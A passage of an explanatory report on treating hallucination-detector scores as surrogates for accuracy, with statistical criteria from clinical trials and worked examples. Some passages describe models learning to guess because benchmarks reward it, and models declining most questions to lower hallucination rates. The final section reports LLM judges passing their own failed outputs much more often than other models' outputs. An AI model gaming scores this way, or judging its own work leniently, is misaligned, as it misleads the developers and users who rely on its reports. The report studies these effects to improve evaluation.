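Loss Truncation and DAE scored 3.9 and 3.0 points higher than the ordinary model, but neither beat a control that copied the same amount. The selector, which was trained on human labels to choose among the four controls' headlines, did beat such a control. With only 200 headlines per system, differences of one to three points could be due to chance. On a second dataset, of how-to articles, the selector again beat the controls, and so did DAE.

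Dreyer and colleagues suggest a combined score, (2 × factuality + rewording) ÷ 3. On their first news collection, the summaries with the least copying score 74.7 and those with the most score 66.5, even though people found errors in 23% of the checked sentences from the first group and 5% from the second. They acknowledge that no weighting is correct in advance. Their other measure, factuality at 50% rewording, is easier to interpret and gives 84.4% for the first model and 68.9% for the second.

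This problem also affects newer models. *BLooP* (2026) makes language models reuse more word pairs from the source, which improved both human and automated ratings of faithfulness. The paper defends the extra copying by pointing out that summaries stayed readable, that the new phrases matched human-written summaries more often, and that one automated faithfulness score rose more than a measure of word overlap. None of this evidence controls for the amount of copying. The method may still be useful to someone who wants faithful summaries and doesn't mind borrowed phrasing.

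### Leaving out the harder claims

Precision can mislead even if the detector never makes a mistake. Suppose a model's typical answer contains 20 claims, ten easy and ten hard. Nine of the easy claims and six of the hard ones are true, so precision is 15/20, or 75%. The developer then adds an instruction to include only well-known facts, and the model drops all ten hard claims. Precision rises to 9/10, or 90%.

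The score has gone up by 15 points, but the model knows exactly what it knew before. The reader gets four fewer false statements and six fewer true ones. In general, if an answer has N claims, of which T are true, and the model drops d claims, of which t are true, precision rises whenever

t/d < T/N

Precision rises if the dropped claims are less accurate than average, even if most of them are true, as they are here.

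A measure that rewards coverage, such as VeriScore, may reflect the loss of true claims, depending on K, the number of supported claims needed for full coverage. With K = 20, the combined score falls from 0.75 to 0.60. With K = 10, it rises from 0.86 to 0.90, because true claims beyond the tenth in the longer answer don't increase its coverage.

Whether the shorter answer is better depends on the true endpoint. If only false statements matter, it is clearly better, because it has one instead of five. If each true statement adds 1 to an answer's value and each false one subtracts c, the longer answer is worth 15 − 5c and the shorter one 9 − c, so the shorter answer is better when c is more than 1.5. A value that high seems reasonable for drug doses, but less so for a list of ideas that someone will check anyway. If the endpoint includes completeness, precision does not measure the harm of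 leaving out true statements, just as the cholesterol results did not measure torcetrapib's harm.

### Declining to answer

A model can also leave out an entire answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that a model may decline to answer. It has known answers, so it avoids many of the problems of checking free text, but its scores still depend on how often a model declines. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the benchmark's results page, gives this definition:

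hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

Right answers do not appear in the formula. The page also reports accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right, and an index that is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Here are three invented models, each with 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
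|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 45 | 15 | 75% | −5 |
| More cautious | 35 | 20 | 45 | 31% | 15 |
| More knowledgeable | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 5 |

The cautious model withholds 30 answers that the original gave, 25 of them wrong. The knowledgeable model has learned the answers to ten questions that the original declined. It makes no more errors than the original, but its hallucination rate is higher because the denominator includes fewer declined questions.

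Real results show the same pattern. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the results page, at 1%. Artificial Analysis (2026) had noted in May that this model declines most questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, at 44. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best index was 4.8.

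A slightly larger relative, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted only 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its hallucination rate was low, at 22%, even though fewer than a third of its answers were right.

GPT-6 Astra is a more convincing case of improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its hallucination rate at maximum effort was 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. That means about 45% fewer wrong answers if accuracy stayed the same, and fewer still if it rose.

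Making a model more cautious has some value. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that most evaluations reward guessing because they score a wrong answer no lower than an admission of ignorance, so models that do well on them learn to guess. The paper recommends changing how the main benchmarks score uncertainty, rather than adding more hallucination tests. In the invented example, the cautious model gives up five right answers to avoid 25 wrong ones. That is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does less than a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. A developer whose endpoint is the number of false statements can fairly report an improvement, but can't claim that the model knows more.

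### What to report beside precision

A few extra numbers distinguish these cases. The table shows four changes to the earlier model, whose average answer has 15 true claims out of 20. Each change raises precision to 90%. For the third change, half the questions are easy (18 true claims out of 20) and half are hard (12 out of 20).

| Change | Precision | True claims per question | False claims per question | Questions declined | Relevant claims |
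|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 15 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Learns more facts | 90% | 18 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Drops hard claims | 90% | 9 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Declines the hard half of the questions | 90% | 9 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Adds 30 true but irrelevant claims | 90% | 45 | 5 | 0% | 40% |

The counts are averages over all questions, including declined ones. FActScore leaves refusals out of its average, so it would not show that the model had declined half the questions. The last row is an extreme version of Ramprasad and Wallace's experiment, in which adding a source sentence raised scores without correcting the original error. Only the first change gives the reader more relevant true statements and fewer false ones.

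For summaries, the developer should also report the share of words copied from the source. Artificial Analysis has also moved towards separate reporting. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts accuracy and hallucination rate as separate parts of its overall index and gives accuracy twice the weight.

These numbers will not show a wording effect if the developer uses the detector itself to label claims as true or false. To test for one, the developer can have another model rewrite the old model's answers in the new model's style, ask people to confirm that the claims haven't changed, and run the detector on the rewritten answers. If they gain as many points as the new model did, wording alone could explain the rise.

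## Statistical conditions within a single comparison

A developer who has reference labels for claims from both the old and the new model can check whether the detector score was a good substitute for accuracy in that comparison. Take an invented case in which the detector passes or fails each claim:

| | Old model | New model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that pass | 60% | 80% | +20 |
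| True among passes | 90% | 75% | −15 |
| True among failures | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| True overall | 74% | 68% | −6 |

The detector is informative for both models, since answers that pass are true more often than answers that fail. Yet its score rises by 20 points while accuracy falls by 6. A developer who had labels only for the old model would have assumed that passes and failures were still true at the old model's rates, and so predicted an accuracy of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%, a gain of 8 points.

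### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition of a surrogate endpoint in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). He proposed that a test for any treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. A detector meets this definition if its score differs between two models exactly when their accuracy does. The definition does not cover the size of the effect.

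Prentice proposed criteria to make the definition checkable. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) write them as four conditions in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*. Let Z be the intervention (0 for the old model, 1 for the new), S the detector's verdict on a claim (1 for a pass) and Y the claim's truth (1 for true). f(Y | Z) is the distribution of Y for a given value of Z.

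1. f(Y | Z) ≠ f(Y): the intervention changes accuracy.
2. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the intervention changes the score.
3. f(Y | S) ≠ f(Y): the verdict carries information about truth.
4. f(Y | S, Z) = f(Y | S): among claims with the same verdict, it makes no difference which model wrote them.

The fourth condition is the central one, and "the Prentice criterion" here refers to it alone. In the example, the first three conditions hold but the fourth fails, because a passed claim is 90% likely to be true if the old model wrote it and 75% likely if the new one did.

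If the Prentice criterion holds, the effect on accuracy depends only on the change in verdicts. For a detector that passes or fails claims, the relationship is simple:

effect on accuracy = (accuracy of passes − accuracy of failures) × effect on the score

With the old model's figures, this gives 0.40 × 20 = 8 points, the prediction that turned out wrong. When the criterion holds and passes are more accurate than failures, a higher score always means higher accuracy.

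This guarantee disappears when a detector has more than two verdicts. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed a dataset with a three-level surrogate to show it. Here are their proportions, relabelled as verdicts on claims:

| Verdict | True, under either model | Share of old model's claims | Share of new model's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Inconclusive | 50% | 60% | 20% |
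| Supported | 80% | 30% | 50% |

The Prentice criterion holds because claims with the same verdict are equally likely to be true for both models. The new model's share of supported claims is 20 points higher, but both models are 56% accurate. The new model has fewer claims in the middle category and more in the categories on either side, and a score that counts only supported claims captures half of that change.

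Merging the contradicted and inconclusive claims, as VeriScore does, would give the merged class an accuracy of 46% for the old model and 32% for the new one, so the merged verdict would fail the criterion. Developers should therefore test the verdict in the form used to compute the score.

### Testing the criterion by regression

The usual test is a logistic regression on the labelled claims from both models:

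log odds that a claim is true = a + bZ + cS + dZS

Here b is the difference between the models in the log odds that a failed claim is true, and b + d is the same difference for passed claims. The Prentice criterion requires both b and d to be zero. In the example, b is −0.41 because the odds that a failed claim is true drop from 1 to 0.67. The odds for passed claims drop from 9 to 3, so b + d is −1.10.

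Buyse and Molenberghs advise testing the interaction, d, first. If it seems to be zero, the developer can drop it and test b alone. Skipping the first step is risky because a new model whose passes are less accurate and whose failures are more accurate could produce a b close to zero in the simpler regression.

Roberts, Elliott and Taylor (2022), in *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models*, describe the test as a comparison of two regressions, one with the treatment alone and one that adds the surrogate. If the surrogate is good, the treatment's coefficient falls to zero in the second regression. In the example, it moves further from zero, from −0.29 to about −0.80. Adjusting for the verdict makes the new model look even worse because it passes more often but is still less accurate.

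The weakness of this test is that a developer passes it by failing to find a difference, which is more likely when fewer claims are labeled. Suppose the developer labels only 50 claims from each model and gets exactly the proportions in the example. The interaction is nowhere near significant, and the test of b gives a p-value of about 0.12. By the usual standard the criterion is met, although passed claims have become 15 points less accurate. With 500 claims from each model and the same proportions, the p-value would be far below 0.001.

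The same thing happened in a real trial that Buyse and Molenberghs analysed. It tested interferon-alpha in 190 people with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart by six months, and the true endpoint was losing at least three lines by one year. The drug did harm, with 54% of treated patients reaching the true endpoint against 38% on placebo. The surrogate was strongly associated with the true endpoint, and after adjustment for it the drug's effect was no longer significant (p = 0.34). All four of Prentice's criteria therefore appeared to hold. But the odds ratio only fell from 1.93 to 1.44 after adjustment, which means that much of the effect remained and the trial was too small to confirm it. Manyara and colleagues describe the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

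Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026) use equivalence testing in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*. They start by assuming that the treatment effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint differ by more than a margin chosen in advance, and accept the surrogate only if the data rule that out. They measure each effect as the probability that a random treated person does better than a random control, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no effect.

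For the two models, this probability is 0.60 for the verdicts and 0.47 for truth. The difference of 0.13 exceeds the 0.10 margin that Hughes and colleagues use in their simulations. Under this method, a small sample counts against the detector because its wide confidence interval will usually extend beyond the margin. The method compares the sizes of two effects, so it does not test the Prentice criterion, and its result depends on the choice of margin, which needs justification.

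### The proportion of the effect explained

The researchers Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin replaced the yes-or-no test with a measure of degree in 1992. Their proportion explained, as Buyse and Molenberghs set it out, is

PE = 1 − (effect of Z on Y after adjusting for S) ÷ (effect of Z on Y)

If the surrogate accounts for the whole effect, no effect remains after adjusting for the surrogate, and the proportion explained (PE) is 1. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate only if the lower confidence limit of PE exceeded a value such as 0.5 or 0.75.

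The calculation is easiest to follow in percentage points. The new model's accuracy changed by −6 points, which splits into two parts:

- +8 points, because more claims pass and the old model's passes were more accurate than its failures
- −14 points, because claims with the same verdict are less accurate than before (0.8 × −15 + 0.2 × −10)

So PE = 1 − (−14 ÷ −6) = 8 ÷ −6 = −1.33.

PE can be negative, unlike a true share, because it is a ratio of two effects that can have opposite signs. It can also exceed 1. If 85% of the new model's passes and 50% of its failures had been true, accuracy would have risen by 4 points instead of the predicted 8, and PE would be 2. A PE above 1 means the old relationship overstated the change in accuracy, a PE between 0 and 1 means it understated the change, and a negative PE means it predicted the wrong direction.

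PE also depends on how it is calculated. Freedman and colleagues' version for yes-or-no outcomes uses logistic regression coefficients, which give about −1.7 here. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews later versions, including some that do not assume a particular regression model. One of these holds the verdicts at the old model's rates and measures the remaining difference, which is −13 points, so PE is −1.17. The versions give different values because the relationship between verdict and truth changes between the old model and the new one, and each version weights that change differently.

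A more serious problem is that PE is often imprecise. In the eye trial it was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would have been 0.22 to 0.75. PE's denominator is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, and when the denominator is near zero, the ratio can take almost any value. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that if researchers could estimate this effect precisely, they would not need a surrogate. A developer would do better to report the two parts, +8 and −14, each with its own interval. The developer can also test whether the second part is zero on average, which is a weaker condition than Prentice's because errors among passes and failures can cancel.

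Buyse and Molenberghs propose replacing PE with two quantities, the relative effect and the adjusted association. The relative effect is the effect on the true endpoint divided by the effect on the surrogate, which they calculate from log odds ratios. For the two models, using percentage points instead, it is −6 ÷ 20 = −0.3. The adjusted association measures how closely the surrogate and the true endpoint are associated within each arm. In the eye trial, the adjusted association was clear, with an odds ratio of 18.5 (interval 8.9 to 38.8), but the estimate of the relative effect was imprecise, at 0.94 (interval 0.20 to 3.15).

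A single study typically yields only one noisy estimate of the relative effect, although every labelled claim adds evidence about the association. Even a precise estimate would describe only one intervention, so it would not show whether score gains predict accuracy gains across many interventions.

### The surrogate paradox

The two models are an example of the surrogate paradox. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) introduced the term for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate improves the outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Later authors also use it when the surrogate, like a detector's verdict, is only correlated with the outcome.

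The obvious explanation is a harmful side effect, as in the failed trials of heart drugs. Chen, Geng and Jia showed that the paradox can occur without one. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, reproduce their example of an imaginary drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats and affects patients in no other way. There are two kinds of patient:

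| | Share of patients | Suppression without drug | Suppression with drug | Good outcome if suppressed | Good outcome if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 70% | 2% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Fragile | 30% | 98% | 79% | 98% | 0% |

On average, the drug raises suppression by 62 points, and suppression raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 points. But the drug raises suppression mainly in robust patients, nearly all of whom would have done well anyway, and reduces it in fragile patients, who depend on it. As a result, good outcomes fall by 4.9 points overall.

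Retraining could raise a language model's detector score while lowering its accuracy. Suppose the retrained model states familiar facts more plainly, so the detector passes many true claims that it used to reject, but the model also gets more obscure names and dates wrong. The familiar facts would raise the score even though the new errors made the model less accurate.

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, showed in 2013 that the paradox can occur only if at least one of three conditions holds. The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate and works in the opposite direction. Something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, so that their association exaggerates the surrogate's effect on the outcome. Or the people whose surrogate improves under treatment may not be the ones who benefit from a better surrogate, as with the robust and fragile patients.

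Three conditions together rule the paradox out. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, credit a set of this kind to Wang and Taylor (2002), and Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, describe a closely related criterion from 2011. Applied to the two models, they are:

| Condition | In the example | What a developer needs to check it |
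|---|---|---|
| The new model's verdicts are at least as favourable as the old model's | Holds: 80% pass, against 60% | Detector verdicts on both models |
| For the old model, claims with better verdicts are at least as likely to be true | Holds: 90%, against 50% | Reference labels on the old model |
| At each verdict, the new model's claims are at least as likely to be true as the old model's | Fails: 75% against 90%, and 40% against 50% | Reference labels on both models |

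The proof applies the old model's relationship between verdict and truth to the new model's verdicts, which gives an accuracy of 82% in the example. The first two conditions guarantee that this figure is no lower than the old model's accuracy of 74%. The third guarantees that the new model's real accuracy is no lower than this figure. In the example, the real accuracy is 68%, so the third condition does not hold.

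With more than two verdicts, "at least as favourable" is a demanding condition, because for every possible cut-off, the share of claims above it must be at least as large for the new model as for the old one. The three-verdict detector fails this condition because the share of claims rated at least inconclusive drops from 90% to 70%.

A developer can check the first condition with almost no effort and the second with labels that may already exist, but neither check would have revealed the problem in the example. The third condition failed, and checking it requires labels on the new model's claims. Those labels would also measure the new model's accuracy directly. Hsiao and colleagues point out that in clinical trials, researchers can test such conditions in an earlier study, but the results apply to a later one only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays the same.

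The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Because the predicted gain was 8 points, accuracy would still have risen if claims with the same verdict had become less accurate by an average of 5 points, but they became less accurate by an average of 14. A developer without new labels would benefit from knowing how large a drop is plausible.

### How much change the conclusion can withstand

The resilience measures of Hsiao and colleagues address this problem. They start with an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new study that measured only the surrogate. They assume that the relationship in the new study resembles the earlier one without matching it exactly. The calculation has four steps:

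1. Use the earlier study to estimate the average outcome at each value of the surrogate, separately for the treatment and control groups.
2. Generate several hundred random variations on these two curves. Hsiao and colleagues offer three ways of doing so, based on Gaussian processes, polynomials and Fourier series.
3. Apply each pair of curves to the surrogate values from the new study, and calculate the effect on the outcome.
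4. Summarise the resulting spread of effects.

The resilience probability is the share of these effects that are negative. Despite the name, a higher value means the paradox is more likely. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the effects, such as the 10th. The resilience set contains all the amounts of variation for which the bound is at least zero.

With a pass-or-fail detector, a simplified version needs only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose an earlier labelled comparison found that 90% of passes and 50% of failures were true for both models. In a new comparison the score rises from 60 to 80 and nobody has labelled the claims. The central estimate is again a gain of 8 points. Now let the four accuracies (passes and failures for each model) vary independently around their earlier values, following a normal distribution:

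| Standard deviation of each accuracy | Resilience probability | Resilience bound (10th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7% | +1.0 points |
| 10 points | 23% | −6.0 points |

The bound stays above zero for standard deviations up to about 5.7 points, which is the resilience set.

The result depends on how much variation the developer assumes, which can't be estimated from the new study because it has no labels. Hsiao and colleagues therefore set it to chosen values. In the running example, the accuracy of passes fell by 15 points, three times the standard deviation of 5 points that a developer might have assumed, so the reassuring 7% would have been badly wrong. The resilience set is more useful because it gives colleagues a specific claim to dispute, that the gain is safe if the accuracy of a verdict rarely shifts by more than about 6 points between models. Past comparisons with labels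 can provide evidence for or against that claim.

### Comparing the same prompts under both models

All the conditions so far compare the old model's passing claims with the new model's. These sets differ because the new one includes claims on prompts where the old model failed. Roberts and colleagues raise this objection to Prentice's criteria, arguing that adjusting for a surrogate's observed value does not give a causal comparison if the treatment has already changed that value.

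In 2002 the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin proposed principal stratification as a solution. Each patient has two potential values of the surrogate, one with the treatment and one without. Researchers group patients by this pair of values and compare outcomes within each group. The comparison is causal because the pair doesn't depend on which treatment the patient received. One requirement for a good surrogate is causal necessity. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, explains this as the rule that treatment can affect the true outcome only if it has also affected the surrogate.

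In medicine, nobody sees both values for the same patient. Liu and colleagues stress that randomisation doesn't solve this, so researchers have to make assumptions they can't test. Their own method considers a range of possible relationships between the two values and reports the surrogate's value in the worst case. This is easier for a developer, who can send each prompt to both models.

Suppose there are 100 prompts and each answer is a single claim. The following counts are consistent with the running example:

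| Old verdict → new verdict | Prompts | True answers, old model | True answers, new model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass → pass | 55 | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Fail → pass | 25 | 13 | 16 | +3 |
| Pass → fail | 5 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Fail → fail | 15 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 68 | −6 |

Where the detector's verdict changed, accuracy moved in the same direction. But on the 70 prompts where the verdict stayed the same, the new model gave seven fewer true answers, which violates causal necessity. The new model is making errors that the detector accepts, mostly on prompts that both models passed, and the overall percentages could not have shown this. Reading the 55 pairs of answers to those prompts might show the developer what the errors have in common.

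Gilbert and Hudgens's *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints* extends the table to a surface for detectors that give a graded score. The surface gives the treatment's effect on the outcome for every pair of potential surrogate values. For a useful surrogate, this effect is near zero where the two values are equal and further from zero where they differ.

Paired answers also reveal harm that averages hide. Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which the Prentice criterion holds exactly and the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate. The treatment improves the average outcome by 3 points but harms 23.5% of individuals. A new model could likewise get many questions wrong that the old model got right, while correcting slightly more of the old model's errors. Users who relied on the lost answers would notice, and a developer with paired labels can count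 those answers.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so some verdicts will change even if the two models are identical. Running the old model twice on the same prompts shows how many changes to expect from chance alone.

### A second measurement of the same text

Blood pressure is a good surrogate for stroke partly because drugs prevent strokes by lowering it. A detector score does not affect whether a model's claims are true, because the detector reads the text after the model has finished it, when the wording of each claim and the facts of the world already determine whether the claim is true.

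- intervention → text → truth
- intervention → text → verdict

A detector's verdict is a second measurement of the text, alongside the human label. If a developer lowered the detector's threshold, more claims would pass, but whether they are true would not change. Some systems use a detector to delete or rewrite doubtful claims before the user sees them. In those systems, the verdict on the draft affects the final answer, but the verdict on the final answer is still only a measurement.

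This difference matters most for the Prentice criterion, which turns out to be the wrong standard for an imperfect detector. In the running example, the detector accepts 54 of the old model's 74 true claims (a sensitivity of 73%) and rejects 20 of its 26 false ones (a specificity of 77%). Imagine a different new model that is 84% accurate, and suppose that the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay exactly the same:

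| | Old model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| True overall | 74% | 84% |
| Claims that pass | 60% | 65% |
| True among passes | 90% | 94% |
| True among failures | 50% | 65% |

The Prentice criterion fails here even though the detector has the same error rates on both models and the score moves in the right direction. When more of a model's claims are true, a claim that passes the detector is more likely to be true, just as a positive medical test is more likely to be correct where the disease is common. So unless the detector is perfect, any intervention that improves accuracy without changing the detector's error rates violates the criterion. Prentice's first three conditions concern only associations and apply as before.

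The proportion explained (PE) is misleading for the same reason. The old relationship predicts a gain of 2 points from the higher score, but the real gain is 10, so PE is 0.2. When sensitivity and specificity stay constant, PE (calculated in percentage points from the old relationship) equals the squared correlation between the detector's verdicts and the labels for the old model, which here is 0.45² = 0.20. For PE to reach 0.75, the stricter value Freedman and colleagues suggested, the correlation would have to be 0.87.

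A low positive PE is therefore no reason to distrust a detector, but a negative one is, because a squared correlation can't be negative. The −1.33 in the running example proves that the detector's error rates changed. PE is usually interpreted causally, as the part of a treatment's effect that works through the surrogate, but this doesn't apply to a detector, for which that part is zero. Taylor, Wang and Thiébaut (2005) examined whether PE supports the causal interpretation in *Counterfactual Links to the Proportion of Treatment Effect Explained by a Surrogate*.

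The three conditions that exclude the paradox do not require the surrogate to cause anything, and all three hold for the more accurate model. Methods that do require it are of no use here, because a detector's verdict has no effect on whether an answer is true. For example, Yin and colleagues derived a test that needs outcomes only from the control group, which would suit a developer who has labelled only the old model's outputs. The test assumes that the treatment works entirely through the surrogate, and it excludes the paradox if the surrogate's own effect on the outcome is large enough. In the running example, that effect would have to exceed 74 points, but it is zero for any detector, so none can pass.

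Resilience measures are still usable, but they centre on the earlier relationship between verdict and truth. For the more accurate model, they would centre on a gain of 2 points instead of 10, which would make a real improvement look fragile.

Principal stratification fits detectors better, because it compares the effects on the surrogate and the outcome without requiring one to cause the other. Strict causal necessity is still too demanding, because an imperfect detector will sometimes give the same verdict to a false answer and its correction. It is more reasonable to expect accuracy to improve most where verdicts improve, and to change little on average where they stay the same.

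For a second measurement, the natural condition runs in the opposite direction from Prentice's. Among claims that are equally true or false, the verdict should not depend on which model wrote them:

f(S | Y, Z) = f(S | Y)

In the running example, the detector accepted 6 of the old model's 26 false claims (23%) and 20 of the new model's 32 (63%).

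## Detector errors that change with the model, and errors in the human labels

A detector that accepts more of the new model's false claims than of the old one's will make the new model look better than it is. A short calculation gives the size of the distortion. If a share p of a model's claims is true, then

pass rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term is the true claims that the detector accepts, and the second is the false claims that it wrongly accepts. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for the old and new models, subtracting one pass rate from the other leaves

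measured change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × real change

The multiplier is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses. Any imperfect detector that beats guessing therefore shows the correct direction of a change but understates its size. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the multiplier is 0.85, so a real gain of 2 points appears as 1.7. Dividing 1.7 by 0.85 recovers the real gain.

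If the error rates differ between the models, the formula has two more terms:

measured change = multiplier × real change + change in sensitivity × p − change in specificity × (1 − p)

Here the multiplier uses the detector's error rates on the old model, and p is the new model's accuracy. The extra terms explain how the score in the running example could rise by 20 points while accuracy fell by 6:

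| Source of the change | Effect on the score (points) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls by 6 points (multiplier 0.50) | −3.0 |
| Sensitivity rises from 73% to 88% | +10.4 |
| Specificity falls from 77% to 38% | +12.6 |
| Total | +20.0 |

Much smaller shifts can reverse a realistic result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example with the same sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.95) as above. The old model gets 63% of its outputs right and the new one 65%. The detector passes 58.55% of the old model's outputs (0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37). If it is three points less sensitive on the new model, perhaps because of a change in style, it passes 58.30% of the new outputs (0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35), so a real gain of 2 points is measured as a loss of 0.25 points.

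More test questions would not help. They would reduce random sampling error, but the detector would still be three points less sensitive on every new batch. In a variant with a real gain of 1.6 points and 1,000 tasks per model, Schultzberg finds that the score falls 58% of the time. With 100,000 tasks per model, the same formula gives a fall about 99% of the time, so the developer would only become more confident in the wrong answer.

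Sometimes a developer knows only that neither error rate differs between the models by more than some limit D. The real change then lies between

(measured change − D) ÷ multiplier and (measured change + D) ÷ multiplier

In the example, where D is 3 points, the real change could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. If we ignore sampling error, a measured gain guarantees a real gain only when it is larger than D. The rise from 70 to 75 described at the start would be safe evidence of improvement if both error rates had moved by less than five points.

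### How far error rates move

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five detectors on 14 datasets in which people had compared claims with source documents. The labels record whether the document supports the claim, so "true" here means "supported". Each detector's error rates varied enormously:

| Detector | Sensitivity, lowest to highest | Specificity, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
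| GPT-4-turbo | 68.5–97.8% | 28.8–85.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.9–92.9% | 40.7–88.2% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 53.2–94.5% | 30.5–90.7% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 49.5–91.1% | 40.7–90.9% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 34.9–90.1% | 33.9–91.2% |

The usual summary figure, balanced accuracy, is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it can hide these differences. On a set of experts' questions, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. But GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while the figures for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B were nearly the reverse.

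A developer normally gives both models the same questions, so variation between datasets would do little harm if the detector made the same errors on both models. Godbole and Jia therefore also compared the systems within each dataset. On one set of dialogue summaries, six systems had human-labeled error rates between 18.6% and 20.4%, too close to tell apart. MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimated all six rates by 11 to 15 points. The bias was large but fairly even, and it created no false differences. GPT-4-turbo underestimated the rates by 7 to 13 points, unevenly enough to make 5 of the 15 pairs of systems look significantly different.

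The unevenness was worse on texts that models had written from Yelp data. According to human labels, Llama-2-70B had a slightly lower error rate than Mistral-7B (19.5% against 21.7%), but Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B estimated 50.8% for Llama and 29.7% for Mistral. A developer who relied on the detector when replacing Llama with Mistral would have seen the error rate fall by 21 points, although it rose by about 2 points according to the human labels.

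Across eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%, either finding a significant difference where the labels showed none or missing one that the labels showed. Godbole and Jia add that no detector found a significant difference in the opposite direction from a significant difference in the labels, but their appendix contains one exception. On a set of long-form questions, people found errors in 3.6% of Llama-2-70B's claims and 8.4% of Mistral-7B's, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa reported 32.3% and 26.2%.

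The detectors rarely ranked two models in the wrong order when the difference between them was clear. But these comparisons were between separate models, some of them far apart in quality, and a developer who retrains a model is usually looking for a smaller gain. The detectors and the models tested are also old, and newer detectors may be more consistent across models.

Part of the variation comes from copying. All five detectors tended to reject supported claims that shared few word pairs with the source. They also tended to accept unsupported claims that shared many, and in summaries and long-form answers they rejected only about half of such claims. If a new model copies more from the source, sensitivity rises and specificity falls, and both changes raise its score.

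A single AUC can also hide differences between models. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.858 to 0.934 for one detector on the outputs of six models. These averaged 0.896, but the AUC for all the outputs pooled together was 0.924. The models' hallucination rates ranged from 9% to 56%, so the pooled AUC also measured how well the detector separated models that hallucinate more from those that hallucinate less.

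A detector's error rates can change even if it treats each kind of claim as before. In an invented example, a model makes 100 claims, of which 60 are true, 20 are obvious errors and 20 are subtle errors. The detector accepts 90% of the true claims, none of the obvious errors and half of the subtle ones, so the score is 64. Retraining then corrects ten obvious errors but turns 12 true claims into subtle errors. Accuracy falls from 60% to 58%, while the score rises to 68.2. Specificity falls from 75% to 62% because a larger share of the errors are now subtle. Validating the detector on the old model's errors would not have revealed this drop.

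### Judges that prefer their own outputs

When the detector is a language model, its error rates may depend on whether it wrote the text it is judging. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 models as judges of their own and one another's outputs. They used tasks whose outputs a program can check, such as writing a reply without commas or code that passes a test. They measured how often each judge passed outputs that had failed the program's check, which is 1 minus specificity, and divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for outputs from other model families.

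On the coding tasks, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B (an open model from OpenAI) and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the 12 judges had ratios below 1. On the instruction-following tasks, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and most were statistically indistinguishable from 1. GPT-5's verdicts on the code were right 97% of the time, so a judge can be highly accurate overall and still have a large bias.

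A judge that passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have a ratio of 20. Suppose this judge compared itself with another model, and both were 65% accurate. If it passed correct answers from both at the same rate, its own score would be 0.19 × 35 = 6.7 points higher.

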